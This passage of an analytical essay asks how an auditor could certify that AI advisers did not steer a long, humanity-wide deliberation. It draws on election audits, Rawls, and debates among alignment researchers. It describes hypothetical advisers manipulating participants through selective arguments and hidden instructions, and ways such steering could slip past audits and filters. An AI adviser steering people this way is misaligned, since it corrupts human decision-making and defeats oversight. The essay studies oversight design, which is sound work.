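The score will tend to fall if the reported winner really lost, because at least half of the valid ballots will be votes for somebody else. If the reported share is right, the score will tend to rise, and the auditor can expect to stop after about 120 ballots. The expected number is 480 for a share of 55 per cent and 3,860 for 52 per cent.

The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots an audit must check. Barack Obama was reported to have won 61.1 per cent of California's 13.7 million ballots in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed his win. Narrow margins require much larger samples. For a margin of 1.24 percentage points in Florida, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) lists about 97,000 draws under an older method and 47,000 under a newer one.

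Risk-limiting audits confirm who won rather than the exact tally, which saves much work. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) contrasts them with audits that treat any discrepancy as a serious problem, even though people and machines will almost inevitably read a few hand-marked ballots differently. A certificate that required no steering at all would fail for a similar reason, since 1,000 panels will surely contain some.

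An auditor could instead ask whether the steering was large enough to change the result. Suppose X needs an average score of 0.50 and finishes at 0.60. In the experiment with 50 adviser-free panels, the standard error was about 0.7 points after allowing for starting scores. If the panels with advisers finished one point higher than the others, the advisers probably added no more than about 2.4 points. X would have passed even if all of that was manipulation, so the auditor need not decide how much of it was. If X had finished at 0.51, the same experiment could not have ruled out that the advisers changed the result. Comparing the influence with the winning margin is perhaps the most useful idea to borrow from elections, though here it covers only influence that came through the advisers.

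### What could serve as the ballots

Election auditors can settle a dispute because they agree on what they are measuring. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) treats the paper votes as the "ground truth", so a full and correct hand count gives the true outcome by definition. Treating them this way is reasonable only if each voter could check that the paper matched her choices.

The paper ballots must also have survived intact. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommends a "compliance audit" of the ballots' custody before anyone draws a sample. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that nobody added, removed or altered ballots, the rest of the audit "might be mere theater". Auditors of the panels would likewise have to check that the logs were complete before sampling them.

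A deliberation has no obvious equivalent of the paper ballot. An auditor could confirm a 52 to 48 result on X by reading about 3,860 of the 100,000 final ballots, but this would show only that the count was correct. A ballot records what a voter chose, not whether she chose it after careful thought or after a year with an adviser that steered her.

A participant's written statement of her views might be a better record, provided no AI helped write it. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) describes a similar problem with voting machines on which a voter makes her choices on a touchscreen and a computer prints the ballot. Most voters don't check the printout, and those who do often overlook errors. If the computer prints the wrong name, even a perfect hand count will reproduce the mistake. A voter who notices the error can't prove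 it, because nobody else saw what she touched. Likewise, a participant who lets her adviser draft her statement may overlook errors in it, and if she notices one, she can't prove that the adviser misstated her views.

Handwritten statements would make one kind of risk-limiting audit possible. Suppose software classifies the participants' statements as 55 per cent supporting X and 45 per cent opposing it. By Lindeman and Stark's formula for comparing individual records, the auditor could confirm the majority at a 10 per cent risk limit by checking 48 randomly chosen statements, if the software had classified all 48 correctly. The organisers would then know that the software had classified people's stated views accurately, but not how people came to hold them.

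Appel and colleagues note that nobody else can directly observe a voter's intention. Election auditors avoid this problem by auditing what she expressed. An auditor of the long reflection cannot do the same, because the complaint is that someone may have tampered with the intention itself.

The adviser-free panels come closest to an independent record, but they only show what other people concluded. The auditor also has no equivalent of an election's full hand count, because even reading every log would not reveal what the participants would have concluded if nobody had steered them.

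### Who has to prove what

Risk-limiting audits put the burden of proof on the reported result. According to Bernhard and colleagues, the auditor typically starts from the hypothesis that the outcome is wrong and keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. There is a good case for doing the same with X, because nobody can undo it and the organisers and developers hold most of the evidence. English courts normally put the burden on whoever challenges a transaction, but they shift it when a trusted adviser's client agrees to something that calls for an explanation.

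An auditor who faces no penalty for false alarms can refuse every certificate. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) identifies this gap in a well-known standard for voting systems, which requires that a software fault can't change the outcome undetectably. Read literally, the standard accepts a system that rejects every result. Appel and colleagues ask for two properties. A system is *contestable* if it can always produce public evidence that something is wrong when its software causes a wrong outcome, and *defensible* if it can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct. If a system isn't defensible, anyone who dislikes a result can falsely claim fraud, and officials can't show that the result was correct.

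How strong the evidence for X should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *H* be the harm of adopting X because of steering, *D* the harm of refusing a sound decision to adopt it, and *p* the chance of steering after the audit. Certifying does less expected harm than refusing if

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If *H* is 50 times *D*, the auditor should certify only when *p* is below about 2 per cent. The audit that misses 5 per cent of steered processes would be good enough, because it leaves *p* at 1.4 per cent, but the one that misses 40 per cent would not. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the organisers could have adopted X without any audit.

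Estimating these harms requires a view of X. An opponent may think that delay does almost no harm, while a supporter who believes that X would end ageing will count everyone who dies in the meantime. Participants could fix the ratio before anyone proposes X, perhaps with one figure for decisions that later generations can reverse and another for those they can't. This is open to the same objection as agreeing a list of banned tactics in advance, since people already know their general outlook.

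An interested party may also want the auditor to refuse the certificate. Someone who opposes a proposal could give a few advisers hidden instructions to support it, and make those instructions easy for the auditor to find. If a refusal counted against the proposal, this would be an easy way to defeat it. A refusal should therefore lead to further deliberation, not to a verdict against the proposal.

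A refusal should also state whether the auditor found steering or could not rule it out. Jamroga and colleagues mention a similar principle for elections, under which officials must either produce convincing evidence that they found the right winner or admit that they cannot. In the earlier example, clean processes are four times as common as steered ones, so even the better audit is wrong in 30 per cent of its refusals, and the weaker audit in 40 per cent.

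### After a refusal

The simplest remedy is to *repeat the deliberation with other advisers*. Appel and colleagues point out that an election rerun on the same faulty equipment may itself have to be rerun. New panels should therefore use models from different developers. They would also need new participants, since the old ones can't forget what they have heard.

Repeating the reflection after a refusal gives a steered process another chance to pass. If its errors are independent, an audit that misses 40 per cent of steered processes has a 78 per cent chance of passing at least one of three steered attempts. For an audit that misses 5 per cent, the chance is 14 per cent. The organisers should set a maximum number of attempts in advance, and the certificate should list every earlier refusal.

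They could also *compare isolated groups*. Suppose four groups of 25,000 deliberate separately, each with advisers from a different developer. Three finish with an average of 0.48 and the fourth with 0.60. The fourth group's advisers may have steered it, or it may have found a good argument that the others missed. To find out, the organisers could pass its main arguments to the other groups in writing, without its advisers. If support rises there too, the fourth group's result probably did not depend on years of selected messages. A catchy fallacy would also pass this test, so the groups would need time to look for replies.

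Another choice is to *narrow the decision*. Humanity might let some volunteers go first instead of making everyone digital, or approve only research into whether digital people would be conscious. A narrower decision needs less evidence because less is at stake. But whoever picks the narrower proposal gains some control over the agenda. A small step can also make the next one hard to refuse, for example if the digital volunteers copy themselves and claim votes.

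The organisers may also be able to *keep the decision reversible*. In a reply in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, the alignment researcher Mark Xu describes a "vague plan" to defer philosophically confusing questions to the long reflection and preserve as many options as possible until then. The same policy makes sense within the reflection. If reversibility reduced *H* from 50 times *D* to five times, the threshold for certifying would rise from 2 to 17 per cent, and even the weaker audit would be good enough. But the decision has to be reversible in practice. If the people who changed are the ones who decide whether to go back, and the same advisers are still talking to them, a steered decision may never be reversed.

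### How the auditor could steer the deliberation

Even an honest body will influence what people decide if it can block humanity's decisions. Dai's argument with Christiano about defences against manipulation shows how this could happen.

The filter Dai considered would flag anything a person was unlikely to say unprompted, so it would also have to predict which changes of mind are natural. Suppose a participant reaches an unexpected conclusion by her own reasoning and wants to tell a friend. Her AI might warn her that doing so will make the friend's AI more suspicious of her, and ask whether she is sure. She may decide to say nothing. If enough people do the same, Dai argued, moral progress will depend more on what the filters predict than on what people think.

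The effect could compound. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 participants are willing to voice some unusual view. Each time developers retrain the filter on what people say, the view looks rarer, and half of those still willing to voice it fall silent. After ten rounds, only about one person will say it. The auditor would see steady opinions and no sign of manipulation.

Dai also feared that people could not repair a bad filter. Anyone who proposed a change to it might be trying to improve it or might be under an attacker's influence, and people would be using that same filter to tell which.

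In Christiano's alternative, the listener's AI explains any error that a message would cause and does not judge the speaker. This is better for people with unusual views, because an unexpected argument with no flaw would get through. But he accepted that when people are working out moral questions together, his proposal would look a lot like Dai's filter. An AI can't point out the error in a new moral argument if nobody yet knows whether there is one.

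The organisers could give up live filtering. The auditor would instead examine a sample of panels after they finished and issue one verdict on the whole process, without rating any individual. Participants would then have much less reason to censor themselves. But the developers would still have a reason to train advisers to steer people away from anything that might look odd to the auditor, because a refusal would harm the developers.

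It would also help if auditors treated an unexpected change of mind as a reason to inspect the adviser's instructions and drafts, but never as grounds for refusal by itself. They would miss some steering that left no other evidence, but that seems acceptable, because otherwise people could improve their chances of getting the certificate by never changing their minds.

Organisers could measure the auditor's remaining influence by leaving 50 randomly chosen panels unaudited and comparing the variety of their arguments with that in the audited panels. Participants would have to know that their panels would not be audited, or they would censor themselves. Interested parties might then find out too, and they could interfere with those panels at the least risk of being caught. The organisers could therefore use the unaudited panels only for this comparison and leave their votes out of the result.

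### Auditing the auditor

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for the AI industry, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Such a body could test the auditor of the panels by secretly planting both steered and clean cases, and publish the results.

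But somebody would then have to check the supervisor, and a government that approves its standards may have views about X. A better final check might be one that any sceptic can repeat, as in some election audits. In an audit in Merced County, California, in 2011, each of the four people present contributed two digits to a number that determined which 198 of the 7,120 ballots they would inspect. Nobody could rig the sample without controlling everyone's digits, and anyone could redo the arithmetic. Jamroga and colleagues similarly justify trust in auditing software on the grounds that, if its inputs and purpose are public, a doubter can rewrite the program from scratch.

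Parts of an audit of the panels could meet this test. Participants could contribute to the lottery that chooses which panels to examine, compare their own copies of conversations with the published hashes, and recalculate the error rates. But they could not repeat a judgement that an adviser's summary left out something important, or easily check an AI that had read 52 billion words. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) observes that any chain of evidence requires some assumptions, even in a well-designed election. The certificate should list the assumptions that participants have to take on trust.

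For those parts, the organisers could let supporters and opponents of X each appoint an auditor, and give both auditors the same records and powers. Bernhard and colleagues think an election result should convince the losers in particular, and a certificate for X would mean more if the opponents' auditor had looked for steering and failed to find it. That auditor might refuse to sign regardless of the evidence, so neither side should have a veto. Each auditor would have to publish evidence that the other could examine. Participants would choose a third auditor by lot from a list that both sides accepted, and that auditor would decide.

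## Whether certifying the process is easier than judging its outcome

Using planted cases, sealed logs and rival auditors takes more work than asking an AI whether X is good. The usual defence is that judging a process is easier than judging its outcome, which could mean three different things.

The claim that certifying the process is easier than judging its outcome could mean three things. It could mean that checking a process takes *less moral knowledge*, since an auditor can discover that somebody altered the logs without taking a view about digital life. It could mean that the check takes *less intelligence*, so that a limited AI could do it even if the advisers were far more capable. Or it could mean that the check gives *enough assurance*, so that people who learn that nobody manipulated the process have good reason to act on its conclusion.

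Checks on the process differ in how much moral knowledge and intelligence they require, and in how much reason they give to accept the outcome. Comparing a participant's copy of a conversation with the published hash takes no moral knowledge and almost no intelligence, but a match gives little reason to accept the outcome. Working out whether an adviser chose its arguments to favour a particular outcome may take little moral knowledge, but the auditor has to predict the effects of those arguments about as well as the adviser does. Whether grief is a vulnerability is partly a moral question, so intelligence alone won't settle it.

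### Cakes, trials and bets

How much assurance a clean process gives depends on what makes its conclusion right. The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three kinds of procedure:

- *Perfect procedural justice*: there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If people want equal slices of a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last slice.
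- *Imperfect procedural justice*: there is an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial ought to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, yet a properly conducted trial can still convict an innocent man.
- *Pure procedural justice*: there is no independent standard, and whatever comes out of a fair procedure is fair. After a series of fair bets, any distribution of the money is fair, as long as everyone bet voluntarily and nobody cheated.

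If the long reflection is like the bets, a trustworthy certificate shows that its conclusion is right. The better audit in the earlier example left a 1.4 per cent chance of steering after a pass, so people could be 98.6 per cent confident in the conclusion, up from 80 per cent before the audit. If the reflection is like the trial, the certificate rules out only steering, and the conclusion could still be wrong for other reasons.

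Now suppose there is a right answer about X, which a clean reflection finds 70 per cent of the time and a steered one 40 per cent of the time. Before the audit, the chance that the conclusion is right is 64 per cent. Passing the audit raises it to just under 70 per cent, and even a perfect audit could not raise it above 70 per cent.

Most views about ethics make the reflection more like a trial. Rawls points out that utilitarians have an independent standard for judging any arrangement, whether it produces the greatest net satisfaction, and so regard institutions as imperfect procedures. The same goes for anyone who thinks, as Ord hopes, that moral questions have true answers for people to find.

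If there is no moral truth, Ord's fallback is the answer that people would converge on under an ideal process. This still doesn't make the reflection a pure procedure in Rawls's sense. Rawls insists that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out. Otherwise almost any distribution of money would count as fair, because a series of fair bets could have produced it. Nobody is going to carry out Ord's ideal process, so the answer people would have reached under it is an independent standard, which a real reflection with deadlines and tired participants may fail to meet.

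Christiano takes a similar view in the comments under his *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He regards reflection as the best available way to capture what people actually prefer, not as the definition of it, and accepts that any particular process could get it wrong. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that even an idealised version of a person could supply an authoritative standard. One of his worries is indeterminacy, which would leave an auditor with no single ideal to compare the panels with.

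The reflection would be a pure procedure only if people agreed to treat whatever they actually concluded as right. They might well do so for some questions, such as who gets which galaxy. But even then, Rawls wants social rules that would make any result fair "at least so long as it is within a certain range". If the long reflection has such a range, somebody has to know its limits, and a record of the process won't contain them.

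### Keeping people safe and then listening

Christiano has proposed a policy for AI systems that requires very little moral knowledge. The AI keeps people safe, lets them deliberate however they like, and keeps as many options open for them as it can. When they have worked out what they want, it does that. The AI has to know that people would rather not be killed or deceived in the next hour, but it never has to know which future is good, a much more controversial question.

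The AI can't simply aim to satisfy whatever people conclude, because it would then have an incentive to steer them towards conclusions that are easy to satisfy. Christiano has sketched a tentative scoring rule to prevent this:

1. At short intervals, perhaps every hour, a person looks at who she has become and estimates what share of her values the change has cost her.
2. Much later, when people understand far more than the original AI did, they score how well things turned out.
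3. The AI's overall score is the final score multiplied by the share of value that survived each interval.

Because the numbers are multiplied, one disastrous hour can ruin the product. An AI that killed someone and replaced her with an obedient robot could not make up for it with thousands of pleasant hours.

Christiano's proposal is probably the best case for the claim about moral knowledge, because people need only detect tampering with the deliberation and can leave open what they ultimately want. But he adds that whoever makes the hourly judgements, with whatever AI help they have, must understand what the AI understands. His proposal therefore doesn't support the claim about intelligence.

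Failing to notice very small losses would be enough to defeat the rule. Suppose a participant spends 2,000 hours a year with her adviser and can't notice a loss smaller than 0.01 per cent an hour. After ten years, up to 86 per cent of what she valued could be gone without her ever reporting a loss.

Many violations are much easier to recognise. If an official forges a statement or an operator secretly instructs an adviser to support X, the auditor can prove it from a few records, without reading 52 billion words or predicting how anybody would react. Limited AIs could do a lot of this work.

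People who disagree about outcomes can still agree to ban forged votes, since neither side knows in advance whom a forger would help. Rawls mentions a related advantage of pure procedures, that nobody has to keep track of everyone's changing circumstances. Similarly, an auditor enforcing a rule against forgery doesn't have to decide how far each participant's opinion should have moved. Agreement is weaker on rules about religious appeals or the selection of facts, because people can guess which side those rules will favour.

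### Whether legitimacy is simpler than values

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, doubts that good process is a simple idea. He uses "legitimacy" for whatever makes reasoning deserve trust, from logical validity to fair trials and democratic votes. He thinks AIs should aim for legitimacy instead of trying to learn human values directly, but he works on the assumption that legitimacy may be complex in the same way that human values are.

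He lists several dozen features that might matter. A limited AI could check some of them, such as whether an argument cites good sources or makes contradictory assumptions. Others are much harder to check. For example, to confirm that no similarly legitimate argument supports the opposite conclusion, an auditor would have to know about arguments that nobody in the panels had made.

The features can also conflict. Demski includes both widely accepted assumptions and reasoning that survives attempts to disprove it. In a slave-owning society, an argument for abolition might have survived such attempts even though few people accepted its assumptions. An auditor who gave more weight to agreement would have rejected the argument, and there is no formula for how much weight each feature should get.

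Demski says legitimacy is certainly fragile in some respects. If people rule out many methods of manipulation but miss a few, the result can easily be catastrophic. An auditor has the same problem, since an interested party that knows which methods the audit misses will use one of them.

Demski hopes that approximate legitimacy can correct itself. An AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimate reasoning would help people find the mistakes in that idea, and the improved version would help them find more. He compares this to a basin of attraction, in which anything that starts close enough to the bottom ends up there. If each revision removed half of the remaining mistakes, ten revisions would leave 0.1 per cent of them, but if each revision increased the mistakes by a tenth, there would be 2.6 times as many. Demski doesn't claim to know that the process converges. He says the argument needs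 a measure of closeness under which an approximately legitimate process cannot go catastrophically wrong, and nobody has one yet.

The first comment under *Legitimate Deliberation* raises a different problem. People have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, so there may be several basins. A community that treats scripture as settled and one that treats nothing as settled could both revise their standards carefully, in their own view, and end up further apart than they began. The commenter recommends making choices that seem legitimate at each step, without demanding a guarantee of where they lead. This may be sensible for participants, but an auditor who followed it could certify only that each step had satisfied the standard people held at the time.

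So the claim about moral knowledge is strongest for a short list of violations that nearly everyone condemns. It gets weaker as the auditor extends the list to subtler kinds of influence, which are the kinds a capable adviser would use.

### Telling good influences from bad ones

A secure reflection has to keep manipulators out and still let in new arguments and moral movements. The LessWrong forum user steven0461 doubts that an AI could do both without already understanding how human values ought to develop. An AI that understood this could compute much of the answer directly, so there would be little need for people to spend centuries looking for it.

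In steven0461's example, somebody reasonably complains that it is unfair that she has less influence over humanity's future just because she hates posting on Facebook. If the AI compensates her and everyone else with a reasonable complaint, its own views about fairness determine the result, and the participants are more or less actors in a play it has written. If it ignores such complaints, some arbitrary feature of the process, such as who enjoys posting, may decide the long-term future.

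The participants could settle these complaints themselves, but people who hate posting would have less influence over that decision too.

Someone can know a procedure is fair without knowing where it will lead. In Rawls's betting example, an inspector who confirms that every bet is fair still doesn't know who will end up with the money. Similarly, an auditor can know that forged statements corrupt a deliberation without knowing anything about the merits of its conclusion.

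The reply fails for influences whose legitimacy depends on the question under discussion. Whether fear of God is a good reason to reject X depends on whether God exists and what he wants, and an AI that knew this would know much of the answer. An auditor can avoid steven0461's objection by not judging such cases, but the certificate then covers fewer influences.

### Going wrong without a manipulator

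An auditor might recognise every kind of manipulation and still certify a reflection that reached a terrible conclusion. Wei Dai (2026) argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that the phrase "long reflection" misleadingly suggests that people mainly need more time to think. He believes human flaws could spoil the result even if aligned AIs sincerely helped.

Dai thinks that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. Morality in practice is partly a status game, which in most places discourages careful thought. He says people are easily led astray by flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical systems such as Objectivism and dialectical materialism, and can also go astray on their own.

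Suppose the members of a panel adopt an eloquent participant's theory of digital consciousness because they admire her. She is sincere and her adviser is fair, so the auditor would rightly report that nobody had manipulated the panel. If most panels reached their conclusions this way, the 70 per cent reliability in the earlier example would be much too high.

One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks Dai counts some useful things as flaws. On this view, moral rules evolved because they helped groups cooperate, which is why philosophers' theories fit them badly, and status gives people a reason to do anything at all. The commenter considers humanity's difficulty with large-scale coordination a much more urgent problem. If that is right, undisturbed reflection may be more reliable than Dai fears, though organising it would still require coordination.

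Toby Ord, who also replied to Dai, regards the long self-correction and the long reflection as parts of the same thing, and is more hopeful about how they would end. He argues that humanity has made great moral progress over three thousand years, often with very few people free to think about such questions. He believes that if people remove the traps they could get stuck in and then allow enough time, "we should get there". The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one species with one history, and the people who call that history progress got their values from it.

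Ord is wary of formalising the reflection, because a formal structure could make people more likely to get stuck. But an auditor needs something formal to audit. The panels in the running example have fixed membership, registered advisers, a list of banned tactics and an end date. Past moral progress came from a disorderly mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, which nobody could have certified. Making a reflection easier to audit might therefore make it less likely to reach the right answer.

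Ord also says he imagined the reflection taking place before anyone builds superintelligent AI, with the help of narrower tools such as theorem provers and Wikipedia. That would make an audit much easier, because the auditor would not face advisers far more capable than itself.

Another commenter uses arithmetic to explain how a person can endorse every step of her thinking and still miss the truth. A woman asked for the prime factors of an enormous number finds 2 and 7, searches for a century without finding any more, and suggests that whatever remains is the last factor. But the remainder has further factors that her search couldn't reach. A hypnotist then convinces her that the answer is 2 × 2, and she is grateful to him for telling her.

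A bystander could expose the hypnotist by multiplying 2 by 2. Moral conclusions have no such test, so the bystander would have to notice the hypnosis itself. Another commenter objected that factorisation has an answer independent of any method, while moral reflection may not. This is the question of whether the reflection is more like a trial or a series of bets. The first commenter takes a position in between, that a good reflection should reject slavery and avoid cults, but that it may not matter exactly how libertarian its conclusions are.

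### Checking and producing

Some of the optimism about audits rests on a general belief that checking something is easier than producing it. For example, multiplying two factors is much easier than finding them, and trying a password is easier than guessing it. John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, thinks people believe this because they have drawn their examples from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is unsurprisingly the easier task within that class.

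Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but no general method can determine whether any given program halts, so in this case checking is harder than producing.

Christiano replied that everyday experience matters more here than such puzzles. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. A customer who receives a program that is too hard to check can ask for a simpler one.

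Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for something that fools the customer too. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano pointed out that hardly anyone would then dare to write papers either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough for delegating work to AI.

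Auditors can also use Christiano's distinction between finding a flaw and confirming it. A security flaw in a program can be extremely hard to find, but once somebody points it out, other people can usually confirm it. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown them. Wentworth was less reassured, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that were hard to recognise even after somebody pointed them out.

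A third person in the discussion noted that confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none. An auditor could fix reported faults for years without ever having good reason to think that none remained. Refusing a certificate is therefore easier than issuing one, because the auditor needs only a single serious violation that others can confirm.

Mathematicians can be confident that a proof has no flaws because everything relevant is on the page. If every step follows from the ones before, so does the conclusion, and a program with no mathematical insight can check the proof line by line. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize a version of this advantage for software, in which checking statements about a program is easier than discovering them.

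A history of persuasion can be misleading as a whole even if every message in it is true and every reply is sound, because much depends on what the adviser could have said and didn't. The conversation log doesn't contain those alternatives. Unsent drafts supply some of them, but not the objections that the adviser learned in training never to write, or those that nobody thought of.

How hard a process is to certify depends partly on how people design it. One commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the example of a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes. Checking a large one is very hard from the number alone, but easy with the two primes. Requiring advisers to hand over their drafts and instructions helps an auditor in the same way.

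Another commenter notes that it is hard to check that a stranger's HTML is harmless, so most websites let users write only in a simpler format that can do little damage. The organisers of a long reflection could likewise restrict advisers to a form that is easy to check, such as answers from a shared library with equal space for each side. But participants would lose the open-ended conversations in which somebody might come up with a new moral idea.

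Even if checking were always easier than producing, it wouldn't follow that checking a process is easier than checking its outcome. Someone who receives the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying, without asking how the sender found them. If there were an equally simple test of whether X is good, people would have little interest in how the panels reached it. The difficulty of judging X is a reason to want an audit, but not a reason to think the audit will be easy.

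### Four cases

Suppose one examiner sees only the records of the reflection process and another sees only its conclusion. The second examiner has ordinary moral knowledge but no special insight into which future is best.

| Case | Examiner of the process | Examiner of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Clean atrocity*: after a fair debate, the panels vote to let everyone who refuses X starve | Certifies it | Rejects it |
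| *Good result by deceit*: advisers hide evidence to win support for a proposal that really is good | Refuses, if the deceit comes to light | Approves, if the merits are clear |
| *Unfamiliar conclusion*: after a fair debate, the panels decide that nobody should live longer than 500 years | Certifies it | Cannot tell |
| *Gross fraud*: officials replace 10,000 of the 100,000 ballots | Refuses | Cannot tell |

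An atrocity such as mass starvation is easier to judge by its outcome than by the process that led to it. Recognising that mass starvation is wrong takes much less moral knowledge than working out the best long-term future, and people might reasonably trust a limited AI to recognise this. If the process met the standard, the examiner broke no rule by certifying it, but it would be an error to treat the certificate as permission to carry out the atrocity.

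Whether the deceit ruins the result depends on which of Rawls's procedures the reflection resembles. If it is like a series of bets, the deceit ruins the result, just as cheating ruins a card game even if the cheat might have won anyway. If it is like a trial, the result may still be right, just as a man convicted on planted evidence may still be guilty. A court still has good reason to quash that conviction, because police officers who get away with planting evidence will probably do it again. Similarly, advisers who deceived humanity into one good decision would still be advising on the next, because an examiner who looked only at the outcome would not have noticed the deceit.

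An audit is most useful when the reflection reaches an unfamiliar conclusion. Most people today would find a limit of 500 years strange and have no settled view on whether it is wise or monstrous. An examiner can at least establish whether the participants heard the objections and whether anyone paid the advisers to support the limit. But if the reflection is like a trial, certifying the process does not resolve Dai's doubts about human judgement.

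Gross fraud is the clearest case in which examining the process succeeds. As with forged statements, an auditor could almost certainly expose it by asking a small random sample of participants to confirm their ballots, provided they answered honestly. Someone judging the outcome might find the winning proposal reasonable and never suspect that most people had voted against it.

### When the conclusion is shocking

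If a single auditor saw both the records and the conclusion, it would have to decide whether a shocking conclusion is evidence that the process was manipulated. It is, if manipulated processes reach such conclusions more often than clean ones.

Suppose an audit leaves a 1.4 per cent chance that the process was steered, and the panels then choose an atrocity. If steered processes do this 5 per cent of the time and unsteered ones 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance of steering rises to 41 per cent. But if Dai is right about human flaws, unsteered processes might choose an atrocity 1 per cent of the time, and the chance of steering rises only to about 6.5 per cent. An atrocity is therefore strong evidence of manipulation only for someone who trusts people to reflect well when nobody interferes. Someone who doesn't trust them can attribute the choice to human flaws instead, but has just as much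 reason not to carry it out.

The same calculation can make moral progress look like manipulation. If a deliberation in 1700 had ended in a vote for abolition, a slave owner auditing it might have thought that honest people would almost never vote that way, and concluded that somebody had probably manipulated them. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* makes both points about a proposal to hold the future to the values of 2026. The commenter argues that if nearly everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, some totalitarian ideology would probably have taken over, but also that past civilisations applying this test would probably have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands.

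Shock is more reliable in familiar situations. Someone whose theory of society requires killing a whole class of people should probably trust the feeling that this is wrong, because people have long experience of killing and of the theories that excuse it. They have no such experience of deciding whether to switch off a computer game in which apparently conscious creatures have evolved. Many of the questions in a long reflection would be more like the second case.

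An auditor that uses the conclusion as evidence relies on some knowledge of which outcomes are bad. The audit was supposed to work without this knowledge, so its defenders can no longer claim that it judges only the process. This is a small concession if the participants agree beforehand on a short list of conclusions that nobody may certify, such as killing people who refuse to take part. The list would mark the edge of Rawls's acceptable range. The concession is much larger if the auditor consults its own sense of shock about every conclusion, because a limited AI's moral views would then influence all of humanity's decisions.

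The auditor could also treat shock as a reason to investigate further without counting it towards a refusal. Suppose a second audit is as accurate as the first but uses different evidence and makes independent errors. If the process passes again, the 41 per cent chance of steering falls to about 4 per cent. The panels would then very probably have chosen the atrocity without anyone steering them. If it was not on the agreed list, the auditor would have no grounds for refusing the certificate, and people would have to reject the conclusion because of its content.
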